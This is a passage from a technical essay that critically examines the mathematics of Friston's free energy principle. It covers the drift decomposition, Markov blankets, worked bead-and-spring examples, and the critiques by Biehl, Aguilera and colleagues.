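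Ergodicity is a substantive assumption too, although *A tale of two densities* calls it mild. Suppose 900 unheated baths stand in rooms at 37 °C and 100 in rooms at 50 °C, and each bath's temperature fluctuates by about one degree. The histogram of all 1,000 temperatures is steady and has an entropy of 1.74, but no single bath's surprisal under that histogram averages 1.74 over time. The baths in cooler rooms average 1.52 and those in warmer rooms 3.72, because no bath reaches the other group's temperatures. In Friston's 2013 simulation of 128 interacting particles, some settings produced violent outbursts that never settled down, so the motion was not ergodic. With most settings it became ergodic after about 1,000 simulated seconds.

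The 2019 monograph assumes that systems are "weakly mixing", a stronger condition than ergodicity because it also requires the influence of a system's starting state to fade. The ten-state machine that counts from 0 to 9 and begins again is ergodic, since it spends a tenth of its time in each state, but it is not weakly mixing, because anyone who knows its present state and the number of steps can work out the first state. An organism that grows, ages and dies satisfies neither condition over its whole life. Friston restricted the 2013 argument to processes that take seconds to hours, and later versions of the principle do not assume a steady state.

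An organism can't observe all its states directly, so in Friston and Ao's account it minimises the entropy of its sensations instead. They show that this is equivalent to minimising the entropy of its states under two more assumptions: each state produces a distinct sensation, and the senses are equally sensitive over the whole range. A thermometer stuck at 37 °C violates the first assumption, because its readings have as little spread as possible even while the patient's fever climbs.

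Friston and Ao then replace the long-run average of surprisal with its value at each moment, and acknowledge that minimising this may find only a local minimum. This is a difficulty in cases such as surgery, where people lie unconscious with an open abdomen, about as improbable a state as most ever enter, to avoid worse ones later.

### Splitting the drift in two

The mathematical phase rests on an identity that needs none of this psychology. It starts from the equation for random motion used for the water bath, with drift f and noise strength Γ, but allows several variables. The current, or flow of probability past each point, is

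j = f p* − Γ∇p*,

where ∇ means the slope in every direction. The bath has only one variable, so at steady state its current is zero. With two or more variables, the current only has to carry as much probability into each region as out of it, so it can run in closed loops. Dividing by p* and rearranging gives

f = −Γ∇ℑ + j/p*.

The first term points down the slope of the surprisal, and the second is the solenoidal flow. In the simplest case one can write the current as j = −Q∇p*, where Q is a constant antisymmetric matrix (each entry is minus the one in the mirrored position). Then j/p* = Q∇ℑ, and

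f = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ.

An antisymmetric matrix turns any vector through a right angle, so Q∇ℑ runs along the contours of equal surprisal. Friston compares the whole motion to walking up a winding mountain path, where height represents the logarithm of probability.

He calls the identity "the key result upon which most of this monograph rests" in the 2019 monograph, but it is much older than the free energy principle. Da Costa and Pavliotis (2022), in *The entropy production of stationary diffusions*, trace the current to work by Nelson in 1967 and credit Graham with recognising the decomposition's importance in 1977. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* lists several other names for it, including the "landscape and flux framework". Da Costa and Pavliotis also prove that, under mild conditions, a density is stationary for a noisy system if and only if the drift splits in this way, with correction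 terms where needed.

The correction terms appear when Γ or Q varies from place to place. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, include them. With the sign convention used here, the full identity is

f = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ + ∇·(Γ − Q),

where the last term measures how the entries of the two matrices change across the space. They do not require the system to be ergodic, so the identity also covers the 1,000 baths. The 2019 monograph avoids the corrections by assuming, in a footnote, that Q is constant, at least locally, and that the noise is equally strong in every direction.

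The corrections can cancel the descent altogether, so a system can have a steady state without its drift descending anything. Suppose a particle with no drift moves between two walls three units apart, and the noise strength rises evenly from 1 at the left wall to 4 at the right. The particle spends more time where the noise is weak, so its density is four times as high at the left wall as at the right, and its surprisal rises to the right. The short identity gives a leftward drift of 1 everywhere. The correction adds a rightward drift of 1, which brings the total to the correct value of zero.

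### Two beads in water

When the noise is uniform, the descent is real, and an example in two dimensions shows how much it establishes. A trap pulls a bead in water towards the centre of a dish, with a force proportional to its distance. In a second dish, an additional force pushes the bead sideways, round the centre. If x and y are the bead's coordinates, its drift in the second dish is

f = (−x + ωy, −y − ωx),

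where ω is the rate of rotation. The first dish is the case ω = 0. With Γ = 1, the bead's position has the same stationary density in both dishes, a bell-shaped hill with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The sideways force only moves the bead around the hill at a constant height. The surprisal is

ℑ = (x² + y²)/2 + 1.84,

so its slope is (x, y), and the drift changes it at the rate

x(−x + ωy) + y(−y − ωx) = −(x² + y²).

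The terms in ω cancel. At the point (2, 1), the bead drifts at 2.2 units a second without the sideways force, and at 7.1 units a second, mostly sideways, when ω is 3. In both cases the drift lowers the surprisal at a rate of 5 per second.

The noise, by contrast, raises the surprisal. In a short time Δt, the kicks increase x² and y² by an average of 2Δt each, so they add surprisal at an average rate of 2 per second wherever the bead is. Since x² + y² also averages 2 at steady state, the drift removes surprisal at the same average rate, and the mean surprisal stays at 2.84, one unit above the lowest possible value. Whenever the bead is within 1.41 units of the centre, which is 63 per cent of the time, its surprisal rises on average because the noise adds more than the drift removes.

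Friston and Ao write that every policy, by which they mean the expected flow, reduces surprise over time. That is true of the drift, but the mean surprisal of a cloud of beads can rise. If the cloud starts with its final shape but five units off-centre, its mean surprisal falls from 15.34 to 4.53 in the first second and then towards 2.84. If all the beads start at the centre, the mean rises from 1.84 to 2.84. In both cases, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the cloud's current density and its stationary density falls, a standard result that Da Costa and Pavliotis derive from the decomposition. At steady state the divergence is zero and cannot fall further.

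The two dishes do differ in entropy production, which Da Costa and Pavliotis measure by how much the motion differs statistically from the same motion run backwards. For this system, it is the average of the solenoidal flow's squared speed divided by Γ, which equals 2ω².

| Rotation rate ω | Surprisal removed by drift, per second | Surprisal restored by noise, per second | Entropy production, in units of k per second |
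|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 18 |

The bead with ω = 3 needs a continuing supply of energy, nearly as much as a cell gets from splitting one molecule of ATP per second, whereas the bead with ω = 0 is at thermal equilibrium and needs none. Both descend the same surprisal at the same rate, so the descent can't distinguish a system that keeps itself out of equilibrium from one already at equilibrium.

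As with the water bath, the surprisal sets no standard that the bead could fail to meet, because moving the trap changes the surprisal too. Friston and Ao call negative surprisal "value", and argue that organisms seek out valuable states, which are the ones they expect to encounter. Taken literally, with an individual's own density, this means that the most valuable place for a prisoner is his cell, because he spends most of his time there.

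The pull down the surprisal slope holds the bead in place, as in Friston's 2019 account. The bead keeps its density when the rotation, which is the solenoidal flow, stops. If the trap is removed instead and only the rotation remains, the mean squared distance from the centre grows by 4 every second, from 2 to 42 in ten seconds. Some accounts of the solenoidal flow have overstated its role. Millidge and colleagues, for example, write that it counteracts the dispersing effect of the noise and so maintains the steady state.

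Solenoidal flow does not always indicate a driven system, either. A weight on a spring in still air, jostled only by air molecules, is at equilibrium, yet it circulates in one direction on a graph of position against velocity. Da Costa and Pavliotis point out that their formula gives such systems an infinite entropy production, because a reversed film would show the weight moving against its recorded velocity. Physicists normally flip the sign of the velocities when they reverse the film, which makes the entropy production zero.

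The formula can also give too low a value when a model leaves out part of the system. It gives zero for the bath with a thermostat, even though the heater is burning fuel, because the bath's one-variable equation cannot represent circulation.

### Separating the two free energies

The two beads also show why variational and thermodynamic free energy need different names. At steady state the divergence is zero for both beads. The bead at equilibrium then has no thermodynamic free energy left to lose, but the sideways force on the driven bead keeps doing work and the water keeps absorbing heat.

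Early papers on the principle often blurred this distinction, as Kenny complained. In 2013, Friston called −ln p* the "Gibbs energy", although it is a pure number, and wrote that minimising free energy enables organisms to resist the second law of thermodynamics, "or more exactly the fluctuation theorem". Friston and Ao went further, writing that a policy allows action to "violate the fluctuation theorem". Neither the first bead nor an organism needs to violate the theorem or the second law to stay within narrow limits. The trap confines the bead to a small region with an ordinary force, at equilibrium, and the organism keeps its temperature steady by burning food.

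In the same paper, Friston and Ao clarify that they mean entropy and surprise in the information-theoretic sense, and that organisms with a steady density are generally far from thermodynamic equilibrium. Millidge and colleagues later described the word "energy" in their account as purely metaphorical, because the results apply to any equation of the right form, whether or not it conserves energy.

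The confusion arose because variational free energy has a similar formula to the Helmholtz free energy of physics. Helmholtz free energy is average energy minus temperature times entropy. Variational free energy is the average of −ln p(s, o) minus the entropy of the approximate distribution q. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* notes that the two formulas match when the temperature is one.

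## Markov blankets and the reading of internal states as beliefs, 2013 to 2021

Friston claims that an organism's internal states represent what lies outside it, and that its actions depend on those representations. This goes further than saying that the organism drifts towards its most probable states. A bead in a trap does that too, but nobody would say that it knows anything about its surroundings. To support the stronger claim, Friston added a boundary, the Markov blanket, to the argument from steady states. The boundary makes it possible to pair internal states with external ones and then call the internal states beliefs about the external ones.

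### The boundary

In *Life as we know it*, Friston divided the variables of a system and its surroundings into external states η, internal states μ and a blanket b between them. The blanket is a Markov blanket if

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b),

which means that anyone who already knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside. The blanket itself has two parts. Sensory states respond to the outside and affect the inside, while active states respond to the inside and affect the outside. For a brain, the sensory states are those of receptors such as the retina, and the active states are those of muscles. Light changes the retina, the retina changes the brain, the brain moves the eye, and the movement changes what light arrives. For a single cell, Friston suggested the membrane as the sensory part and the protein filaments beneath it as the active part.

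According to Friston, a candle flame can't have a Markov blanket, because gas streaming from its surface destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once. Flames still persist, so having a blanket is an extra premise that doesn't follow from persistence alone. Friston thought almost everything else has one, because most forces act over short distances and whatever lies between two distant regions should separate them. Critics later challenged that assumption.

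### Three beads on springs

A simple mechanical system shows how the rest of the argument works. Three beads lie in a row in warm water between two walls. Four identical springs connect the left wall to the first bead, each bead to the next, and the last bead to the right wall. Let η, b and μ be the distances of the left, middle and right beads from their resting places, in units that make the stiffness of each spring and the thermal energy kT equal to 1. The energy in the springs is

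½ [η² + (η − b)² + (b − μ)² + μ²],

and at thermal equilibrium the probability of an arrangement is proportional to e raised to minus this energy. That makes the stationary density a bell curve in three dimensions. Multiplying out the brackets gives its precision matrix, the inverse of the matrix of variances and covariances:

| | η | b | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 2 | −1 |
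| μ | 0 | −1 | 2 |

When variables jointly follow a bell curve, a zero in this matrix means that two of them are independent once the others are known. Da Costa and colleagues use this as their test for a blanket, and the middle bead passes because the corner entries are zero. When the middle bead's position is unknown, the outer beads have a correlation of 1/3, because both tend to follow the middle one.

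When the middle bead is at b, each outer bead has an average position of b/2, with a variance of 1/2. For a given b, the average position of the right bead therefore determines that of the left bead. The synchronisation map, σ, converts the first average into the second. Here the two are equal, so σ(μ) = μ. In *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, Parr, Da Costa and Friston (2019) gave an earlier form of the map, which pairs the most likely states instead of the averages.

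Da Costa and colleagues next turn a position into a belief by assigning to each internal state μ a probability distribution over the external states, q_μ(η). This distribution is a bell curve with mean σ(μ) and, by definition, the true variance of η given b. An internal state of 1 therefore stands for a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1/2. At b = 2 this is exactly the posterior, p(η | b), which is the true distribution of the left bead given the middle one. Friston explains in a footnote to his 2019 monograph that "belief" here means a conditional probability density, not a proposition that someone accepts.

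### The free energy of a bead

Variational free energy has the same form as in the doctor's case. The blanket state takes the place of the thermometer reading, and the divergence measures the mismatch between the assigned distribution and the posterior:

F(b, μ) = −ln p(b) + KL[q_μ(η) ‖ p(η | b)].

(Da Costa and colleagues also add the surprisal of the internal state given the blanket, but for a given b, both versions have their minimum at the same μ.) The middle bead's position has a variance of 1, so its surprisal at b = 2 is 2.92. The mismatch between two bell curves of equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, which here is (μ − b/2)². If the right bead is at 1, the mismatch is zero and the free energy is 2.92. If it is at 1.5, the mismatch is 0.25 and the free energy is 3.17. While the middle bead stays at 2, moving the right bead can't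 bring the free energy below 2.92. With both beads at rest, the free energy would be 0.92.

The slope of F with respect to μ is 2μ − b. The two springs exert forces of b − μ and −μ on the right bead, for a total of b − 2μ, which is minus the slope. The right bead therefore literally moves down the gradient of its variational free energy. The rule that springs pull in proportion to how far they stretch gives the same equation of motion. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* makes the general claim that when a system has a steady state and a blanket, a description of how its internal states move is equivalent to a statistical interpretation of the same movement.

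In 2013 Friston found it curious that internal states climb towards the peak of a density that includes the external states, although the external states never act on them directly. The internal states behave "as if they know where they are" in a space hidden from them. He explained this by noting that the flow at each point is an average over the external states. In the bead example, the force on the right bead does not contain η, and need not, because the middle bead already carries whatever influence the left one has.

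The exact match between belief and posterior holds for the average internal state, but the bead is rarely at that average. Its squared distance from b/2 has a mean of 1/2, so the mismatch averages 0.5, twice that of the bead at 1.5. Gluing the right-hand bead to its resting place would lower the average mismatch to 0.17 under the same assignment. The glued bead would have better "beliefs" than the free one, although it responds to nothing. A larger internal system could do better than either, because its average activity would scatter less.

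Friston's first proof, in 2013, also claimed too much about the mismatch, arguing that the equation of motion forces it to be zero. Motion depends only on the slope of the free energy, and a constant mismatch has no slope. For example, assigning each position of the right bead a much more confident belief, with a variance of 1/200 instead of 1/2, adds 1.81 to the free energy everywhere but does not change how the bead moves. In a 2020 critique of the 2013 paper, Biehl and colleagues noted that the mismatch has no upper limit. Friston, Da Costa and Parr accepted this in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020). They called it unremarkable in itself, but replied that it highlights the difference between exact and approximate inference.

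By then Friston could also remove the mismatch by defining the assigned distribution as the true posterior. The free energy then equals the surprisal, so anything that descends one descends the other. He acknowledged in the 2019 monograph that this version could be read as a mathematical "sleight of hand", and he thought the approximate version more interesting in practice.

### The surroundings as observer

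The definition of a Markov blanket does not specify which side is the organism. Swapping η and μ leaves the precision matrix of the beads unchanged. The left bead's average position encodes an exact posterior about the right bead, and the left bead descends its own variational free energy. Describing the right bead as inferring its surroundings is therefore no more justified than describing the surroundings as inferring the right bead.

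Dividing the blanket into sensory and active states does not break the symmetry between inside and outside. For the outside, a muscle works as a sense organ, because it responds to the brain and affects the outside, and the retina works as a muscle, because it responds to the outside and affects the brain. On this definition, the sea infers the state of a fisherman just as the fisherman infers the state of the sea.

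Parr and colleagues accept a related consequence, that the interpretation depends on the scale at which one identifies the blanket. They describe a population whose internal states appear to infer those of other populations. If the analyst then picks out one individual as the system of interest, the rest of that population goes from inferring to being inferred by the individual. This is consistent, but it makes inference depend on where an analyst draws the system's boundary, whereas a biologist who says that a bat infers the position of a moth usually intends a claim about the bat.

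### The simulated soup

Friston called his 2013 simulation of 128 particles a primordial soup. The particles moved in a plane, and each had three "electrochemical" states, which varied according to the Lorenz equations, a standard model of chaos. Particles less than one unit apart influenced each other's electrochemical states. They repelled each other strongly at close range, but those whose electrochemical states were in step also attracted each other, though less strongly. Friction slowed the particles, and another force drew them all towards the centre. Friston prevented a randomly chosen third of the particles from influencing the electrochemical states of the others.

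After 2,048 simulated seconds, Friston listed which particles had been close enough to influence each other at any time in the last 256 seconds. From this list he calculated how strongly each particle belonged to the most interconnected cluster, and took the top eight as the internal states. The blanket consisted of every other particle that influenced one of the eight, was influenced by one, or influenced a third particle that one of the eight also influenced. Of the 128 particles, 82 remained outside, which leaves 38 for the blanket. On a map of the soup, the blanket particles surrounded the eight, with the active particles supporting the sensory ones. Friston compared the arrangement to a cell with its membrane and internal skeleton.

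This procedure would have produced a blanket for any eight particles, so finding one is not a result. The rule comes from the study of networks of random variables, and Friston and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it can't be applied directly to the influences between the parts of a system that changes over time. Knowing which particles influence which does not establish that the inside is independent of the outside once the blanket's state is known.

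Friston then tested whether the internal states carried information about the outside. He summarised the electrochemical activity of the eight internal particles over the last 512 seconds as 32 patterns, using values from up to 16 seconds before and after each moment. He then fitted a combination of these patterns to the movement of each outside particle, and repeated the analysis with the outside movements reversed in time to see how good a fit could arise by chance. Five of the 82 outside particles had a better fit than any in the reversed data. The probability of this happening by chance was about 0.0005. The best fit was for the particle furthest from the internal ones.

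This result is good evidence of a statistical dependence between internal states and outside events. Friston compared the dependence to the way fish sense movement in the water, but also to Huygens's pendulum clocks, which synchronised through tiny movements of the beams supporting them. Such clocks would pass the same test. Friston also acknowledged that the result does not show whether the internal states predict the outside events or help to cause them.

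In a last set of runs, Friston stopped the active, the sensory or the internal particles from influencing the electrochemical states of their neighbours. The structure broke up in all three cases, whereas it held together for 512 seconds without this interference. He interpreted this as evidence that the particles' activity maintains their structure, as an organism's does. The runs do show that the structure depends on electrochemical exchange, but the force law seems enough to explain the break-up without any reference to beliefs. Friston had written the attraction between particles so that it works only when their electrochemical states are in step, and neighbours are less likely to stay in step with a particle that can't influence them. In the original run, the particles he had disabled from the start all ended up at the edge of the soup.

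In the paper's abstract, Friston called life an "inevitable and emergent property" of any ergodic system with a Markov blanket. He was more careful in the conclusion, where he wrote that the simulations are a long way from accounting for complex cells and that the universe probably contains an uncountable number of Markov blankets. He asked whether this makes lifelike behaviour ubiquitous, and conjectured that the blankets of living things have especially low entropy, which the simulations did not test.

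### The conditions for the proof

Friston called the 2013 argument a heuristic proof. Da Costa, a mathematician, writes in his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience (Da Costa, 2023)*, that the principle was a physicist's intuition without rigorous foundations when he first worked with Friston. In their 2021 paper, Da Costa and colleagues proved the inferential part as a theorem whose assumptions can be stated exactly.

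The system and its surroundings must together be at a steady state with a Gaussian density, and that density must have a Markov blanket. The synchronisation map must also exist, which requires that any two blanket states corresponding to the same average internal state also correspond to the same average external state.

The last condition can fail. Suppose an eye has two light receptors, one on each side, and the internal state responds only to their total. A lamp on the left gives readings of 2 and 0, and a lamp on the right gives 0 and 2. The average internal state is the same in both cases, so no function of it can recover the lamp's position. Da Costa and colleagues show that if the internal states have at least as many variables as the blanket, and the precision matrix entries linking the two are drawn at random, the map exists with probability one. The same reasoning applies when the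 organism and its surroundings swap roles. The surroundings usually have far more variables than the organism's boundary, so they meet the condition on the number of variables more easily than the organism does.

The theorem does not require the system to consume energy, since the three beads satisfy every condition while at thermal equilibrium. It does not require noise either, since the proof allows completely deterministic motion. A blanket in the density also does not rule out direct influence between internal and external states. Da Costa and colleagues give an example in which circulating flow makes these states influence each other directly. Its precision matrix differs from that of the beads only in the signs of its off-diagonal entries. In his thesis, Da Costa says it has since become clear that the proper boundary is a blanket over whole trajectories, not over momentary states.

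For densities that are not bell curves, Da Costa and colleagues propose fitting a bell curve around a peak. The internal states then appear to perform approximate inference, with accuracy limited by how well the curve fits.

They also simulated what happens after an improbable blanket state. Free energy, averaged over many runs, fell almost steadily as the system returned to its usual states. They explain that this happens simply because states with high probability have low free energy. The average can still rise for a while where circulating flow dominates, and in one simulation the flow first carried the internal state from a region where its "inference" was accurate to one where it was not.

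### Active states and control

The same theorem covers action. If the blanket has sensory states s and active states a, then for any given s the average active and internal states minimise the free energy. For a bell curve, this means minimising a weighted sum of squares and products of s, a and μ, with weights from the precision matrix. Engineers design controllers by minimising functions of this form, so Da Costa and colleagues describe the active states as performing stochastic control, with zero as the target.

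They extend the comparison to PID control, which they say, together with a simpler version that ignores the derivative, accounts for over 90 per cent of the controllers in engineered systems. A PID heater responds to the present temperature error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. If the sensory state can be expressed in terms of a chain of variables that stand for these quantities, the average active and internal states minimise a cost that includes all of them. The stationary density and that chain together determine how strongly the system responds to each quantity.

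Adding a fourth bead shows how little "control" may involve. The beads η, s, a and μ now sit in a row between the walls, connected by five identical springs. Friston and colleagues draw a simple cell in this order, with the active states just inside the sensory ones. If the sensory bead is at 3, the average positions of the active and internal beads are 2 and 1, which are also the positions that minimise the cost. With the active bead at 2, the spring between the two beads pulls the sensory bead back with a force of 1. If someone held the active bead at its resting place, the same spring would pull with a force of 3. The "optimal" action therefore does less to restore the sensory bead than not moving would. A controller built to return the sensory bead to rest quickly would move the active bead to the opposite side of its resting place.

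The active bead's position is optimal only in the sense that it minimises the energy of the springs for a given s. In one simulation, Da Costa and colleagues show active states that appear to compensate for the sensory ones, rising as the sensory states fall sharply. They attribute this pattern to the circulating flow, but the minimisation result does not depend on that flow. The theorem alone therefore does not establish that active states counteract disturbances. Friston made a similar concession in 2013, writing that the resulting homoeostasis is "as illusory as the free energy minimization upon which it rests".

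### Labelling a belief and computing one

Da Costa and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, each average internal state can be labelled with a probability distribution that is the exact posterior for the external states. They usually word this carefully, writing that internal states "appear to" infer or "look as if" they do. The label relies on the synchronisation map, and constructing that map requires the joint density of the inside, the boundary and the outside. An analyst who can see all three can construct it. The system has access to the outside only through its blanket, and the theorem does not show that the system represents or consults the map.

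One can test whether the system corrects its beliefs by changing the surroundings, for example by replacing the spring between the left wall and the left bead with one three times as stiff. When the middle bead is at 2, the left bead now averages 0.5 instead of 1, with a variance of 1/4. The right bead still averages 1, because nothing on its side has changed. Under the old labels, the right bead's belief is now wrong, with a mismatch of 0.65. It will stay wrong indefinitely, because the springs pull the bead back towards b/2 but do not adjust b/2 itself.

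Under the theorem, however, the mistake disappears. The new arrangement has its own stationary density, which gives a new synchronisation map, σ(μ) = μ/2, and a new variance for the labels. An internal state of 1 now represents a bell curve with mean 0.5 and variance 1/4, which is exactly right. The analyst has reinterpreted the bead's internal states without the bead revising anything, and can do the same after any change that leaves the theorem's conditions intact.

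An animal that learns behaves differently. If a tone that usually meant food now seldom does, a rat gradually stops running to the feeder when it hears the tone. Its response to the same sensory state has changed to fit the new probabilities. An experimenter can detect this change without relabelling anything, and can look for the brain mechanism that produces it. Such evidence would support the claim that a system computes a belief and corrects it, whereas a synchronisation map would not, because the beads have one too.

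No organism had been put through even the weaker test when the 2021 paper appeared. Da Costa and colleagues call accounting for data from real systems an outstanding challenge. They suggest recording an organism's internal states, its surroundings and everything at the interface between them, then testing whether the internal states and surroundings are independent given the interface, and whether a synchronisation map exists.

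The theory is also used to design systems that actually carry out the computations. Friston and colleagues call the derivation on its own "just a theoretical exercise", and say it becomes more interesting when someone writes down a probabilistic model and builds a system that lowers its free energy under that model. Such a robot stores its model, calculates how far its predictions are from its sensor readings, and adjusts its estimates and movements accordingly. Its estimates can be wrong when judged against the model, which its designers fixed in advance. But it has those estimates because its designers built it to calculate them, and it would have them even if it never reached a steady state.

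## Whether the required boundaries exist, 2021 to 2026

Da Costa and colleagues proved that an analyst can label internal states with beliefs about the outside if the stationary density has a Markov blanket. Friston expected almost everything to have one, because most forces act over short distances. From 2021 on, several groups found that short-range forces do not, in general, guarantee a Markov blanket. The debate has since shifted to how completely a boundary must screen the inside from the outside.

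### Two definitions of a blanket

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found two definitions of a blanket in Friston's papers. In his 2013 argument, Friston assumed that external states do not directly affect the drift of internal or active states, and that internal states do not directly affect the drift of external or sensory states. The definition in later papers instead requires internal and external states to be independent in the stationary density, given the blanket. In his 2019 monograph, Friston claimed that the first condition implies the second.

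Biehl and colleagues showed that the absence of direct influence between internal and external variables neither implies nor follows from their independence given the boundary, which consists of the sensory and active variables. One of their examples has one variable of each kind, and the internal and external variables don't directly influence each other. They still have a correlation of 0.15 when the sensory and active variables are known. In another example, the internal variable acts directly on the external one, but the strengths of the influences are tuned so that the two are independent given the boundary.

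A simpler system shows why a lack of direct influence is not enough. Suppose the temperature outdoors, η, affects the temperature of a thick wall, b, which affects the temperature of a room, μ. Each is a departure from its own long-run average, and the model ignores any influence in the other direction. Each variable decays at a rate of 1 per hour and has a noise strength Γ of 1, so the drifts are

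−η for the outdoors, η − b for the wall, and b − μ for the room.

At steady state the average of any product of two variables stays constant. The average of ηb, for example, gains var(η) every hour from the drift and loses twice cov(η, b). Since var(η) is 1, cov(η, b) must be 1/2. The same reasoning gives 3/2 for var(b), 1/4 for cov(η, μ) and 7/8 for cov(b, μ). For bell curves, the covariance that remains once b is known is

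cov(η, μ | b) = cov(η, μ) − cov(η, b) cov(b, μ) / var(b) = 1/4 − 7/24 = −0.042.

A blanket requires the remainder to be exactly zero. Here it is negative because the wall's present temperature does not determine its past temperatures. If the wall is at its average temperature now and it is warm outdoors, the wall has probably been warming up, and the room is still responding to the earlier, cooler wall. When b is 0 and η is 2, the room averages −0.1.

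An observer with a complete record of the wall's past temperatures would learn nothing more about the room from the weather. The wall is therefore a Markov blanket over whole trajectories, but not over momentary states. Da Costa's thesis recommends using blankets over trajectories.

A dependence this small may seem negligible, but its size depends on how strongly each variable drives the next:

| Strength of each influence | Correlation of η and μ, b unknown | Correlation of η and μ, b known |
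|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | −0.003 |
| 1 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.38 | −0.36 |

In the last row, controlling for the wall's temperature reverses the sign of the correlation but barely reduces its size. The three beads on springs had an exact blanket because the middle bead pulled on its neighbours as hard as they pulled on it, whereas the room never affects the wall.

### Errors in the original proof

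Friston's 2013 proof also depended on writing the drift of the internal states in terms of how surprisal changes with those states, without any circulation linking them to the boundary. Biehl and colleagues pointed out that the general equation of motion includes such circulation and that Friston had not stated the assumptions needed to remove it. The 2019 monograph restored some of the missing terms, but the result is still not general.

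When b is 1 and μ is 0, the room with the wall warms at 1 degree an hour. The slope of the surprisal with respect to μ accounts for 0.43 of this, and solenoidal flow linking the room to the wall accounts for the remaining 0.57. Friston's shortened equation therefore gives less than half the actual warming rate.

The central claim of the 2013 paper, its "free energy lemma", was that beliefs about the outside can always be assigned to internal states so that the internal and active states descend the resulting free energy. Biehl and colleagues disproved this with a system of four variables that each decay at a rate of 1 and have unit noise. The only interaction is that the active state a pushes the external state η with a strength of 1/2. The internal state neither affects nor responds to the other variables, so the system satisfies both definitions of a blanket.

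When the active state is at a, the external state has an average of a/4 and a variance of 17/16. Suppose the internal state assigns it a belief with mean m. The free energy is the surprisal plus the divergence between belief and posterior, and its slope with respect to a is

a + (a − 4m)/17.

The active state drifts at −a, so the lemma holds only if the second term vanishes, which requires m always to equal a/4. But m can depend only on the internal state, which is independent of a, so no assignment of beliefs can satisfy the lemma. If m is fixed at 0, for example, descending the free energy would return the active state to rest about 6 per cent too fast.

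Biehl and colleagues left open whether someone could repair the argument. They also noted that their criticism does not affect work that assumes from the start that an agent minimises free energy, such as the design of active inference robots.

### The conditions that Friston added

In their reply, Friston and colleagues accepted that the two definitions of a blanket are independent and that the early papers had not made this clear. They called all of the observations interesting and some correct, but denied that any undermines the principle. On the lemma, they said that the beliefs belong to the average internal state for a given blanket state, not to the internal state at any moment, and acknowledged that the 2013 paper had not specified this. The revised version excludes the counterexample because the average internal state there is zero whatever the active state is, so no synchronisation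 map exists.

This change has a drawback that Biehl and colleagues had already identified. The average internal state for a given blanket state is a function of the blanket state, so it cannot contain any information about the outside that the blanket lacks. If the blanket is exact, the actual internal state adds nothing either. In the bead example, once the middle bead is known, the right bead does not help predict the left one. It is then unclear why the beliefs should belong to the inside when an analyst could read them directly off the boundary.

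Friston and colleagues also gave conditions on the flow that are sufficient for a blanket. The external and active states must be independent given the other states, and so must the internal and sensory states. Solenoidal flow can circulate between external and sensory states, and between active and internal states, but it cannot link one pair to the other. They suggest that air and an eardrum might circulate together, as might the parts of a brain that control breathing and the muscles they drive.

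These conditions guarantee a blanket, but they are strict. With one variable of each kind and equal noise, they require the sensory and active states to influence each other equally strongly. The four beads satisfy this because a spring pulls equally on both its ends. The wall and the room do not, because the influence runs only from the wall to the room.

Friston and colleagues give a mercury thermometer as an everyday example. The temperature of the surroundings is the external state, the temperature of the mercury is the sensory state, its volume is the active state, and the height of the column is the internal state. Once the volume is known, also knowing the outside temperature doesn't help predict the height. This holds only because the volume determines the height in a tube of a given width. Any other variable, even one unrelated to the thermometer, would also be independent of the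 height once the volume is known.

### How many linear systems qualify

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often such conditions hold. They studied linear systems with weak influences, for which they could calculate the stationary density as a series of increasingly small corrections. At the first correction every system that obeys the rule about direct influence has a blanket. At the second, with unit noise, the entry in the precision matrix that links inside and outside becomes

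−¼ (C_ηs C_μs + C_ηa C_μa),

where C_ηs is the strength with which the sensory state influences the external one, and the other symbols follow the same pattern. If all four strengths are 0.2, the entry is −0.02, which leaves a correlation of about 0.02 between inside and outside.

The two terms arise for the same reason as the effect of the wall. A sensory state that influences both the outside and the inside affects each through its recent past, which cannot be determined from its present value. The entry vanishes if the two terms happen to cancel or if each boundary state affects only one side. In a circular loop, for example, the outside drives the sensory state, which drives the inside, which drives the active state, which drives the outside. Such a loop has a blanket to this order, but with stronger influences the inside and outside again depend on each other given the boundary.

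The condition on solenoidal flow excludes more systems. To first order, the solenoidal link between the internal and sensory states is half the difference between their influences on each other. Since the internal state may not influence the sensory one directly, the link disappears only if the sensory state does not influence the internal one either. Aguilera and colleagues found that the remaining systems are chains running from external to sensory to active to internal states, in which neighbours influence each other equally. In these chains, circulation can occur within a group of states but not between groups.

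They argue that living things seldom fit this description, because exchanges between an organism and its environment are asymmetric. A lamp changes an eye's activity, for example, but the eye does not change the lamp. They conclude that suitable systems occupy a "very narrow space of parameters". Exact symmetry almost never occurs if the strengths of the influences are picked at random, but physics sometimes enforces it. Passive springs in water at a uniform temperature have symmetric influences without any tuning, because of how forces and thermal equilibrium work. The difficulty arises for systems that fuel keeps away from equilibrium, which include every organism.

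### Average motion and the motion of an average

Aguilera and colleagues raised a further objection that applies even when a blanket exists. In several papers, Friston and his co-authors move from the average flow of the states at a given blanket state to the change in the average state over time, which is a different quantity.

In the three-bead example, the right bead's average position can change even though its average flow is zero at every fixed position of the middle bead. When the middle bead is at b, the right bead's average position is b/2, where the springs exert no net force on it, so its average flow is zero. When the middle bead moves from 2 to 1, the corresponding average position of the right bead moves from 1 to 0.5. This average internal state is always at the minimum of the free energy for the current b, and it moves only because the minimum moves.

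The bead's momentary state does drift down the free energy gradient whenever the bead is away from b/2, but the revised principle no longer uses that state to encode beliefs.

In simulations, Aguilera and colleagues compared the most likely external state, recalculated as the blanket changed, with a variable that followed the average flow. Only the second variable drifted away at random, and it did so even when the noise was very small, because errors accumulated. They also describe a two-variable system whose actual motion spirals in towards a resting point while its average flow points outwards.

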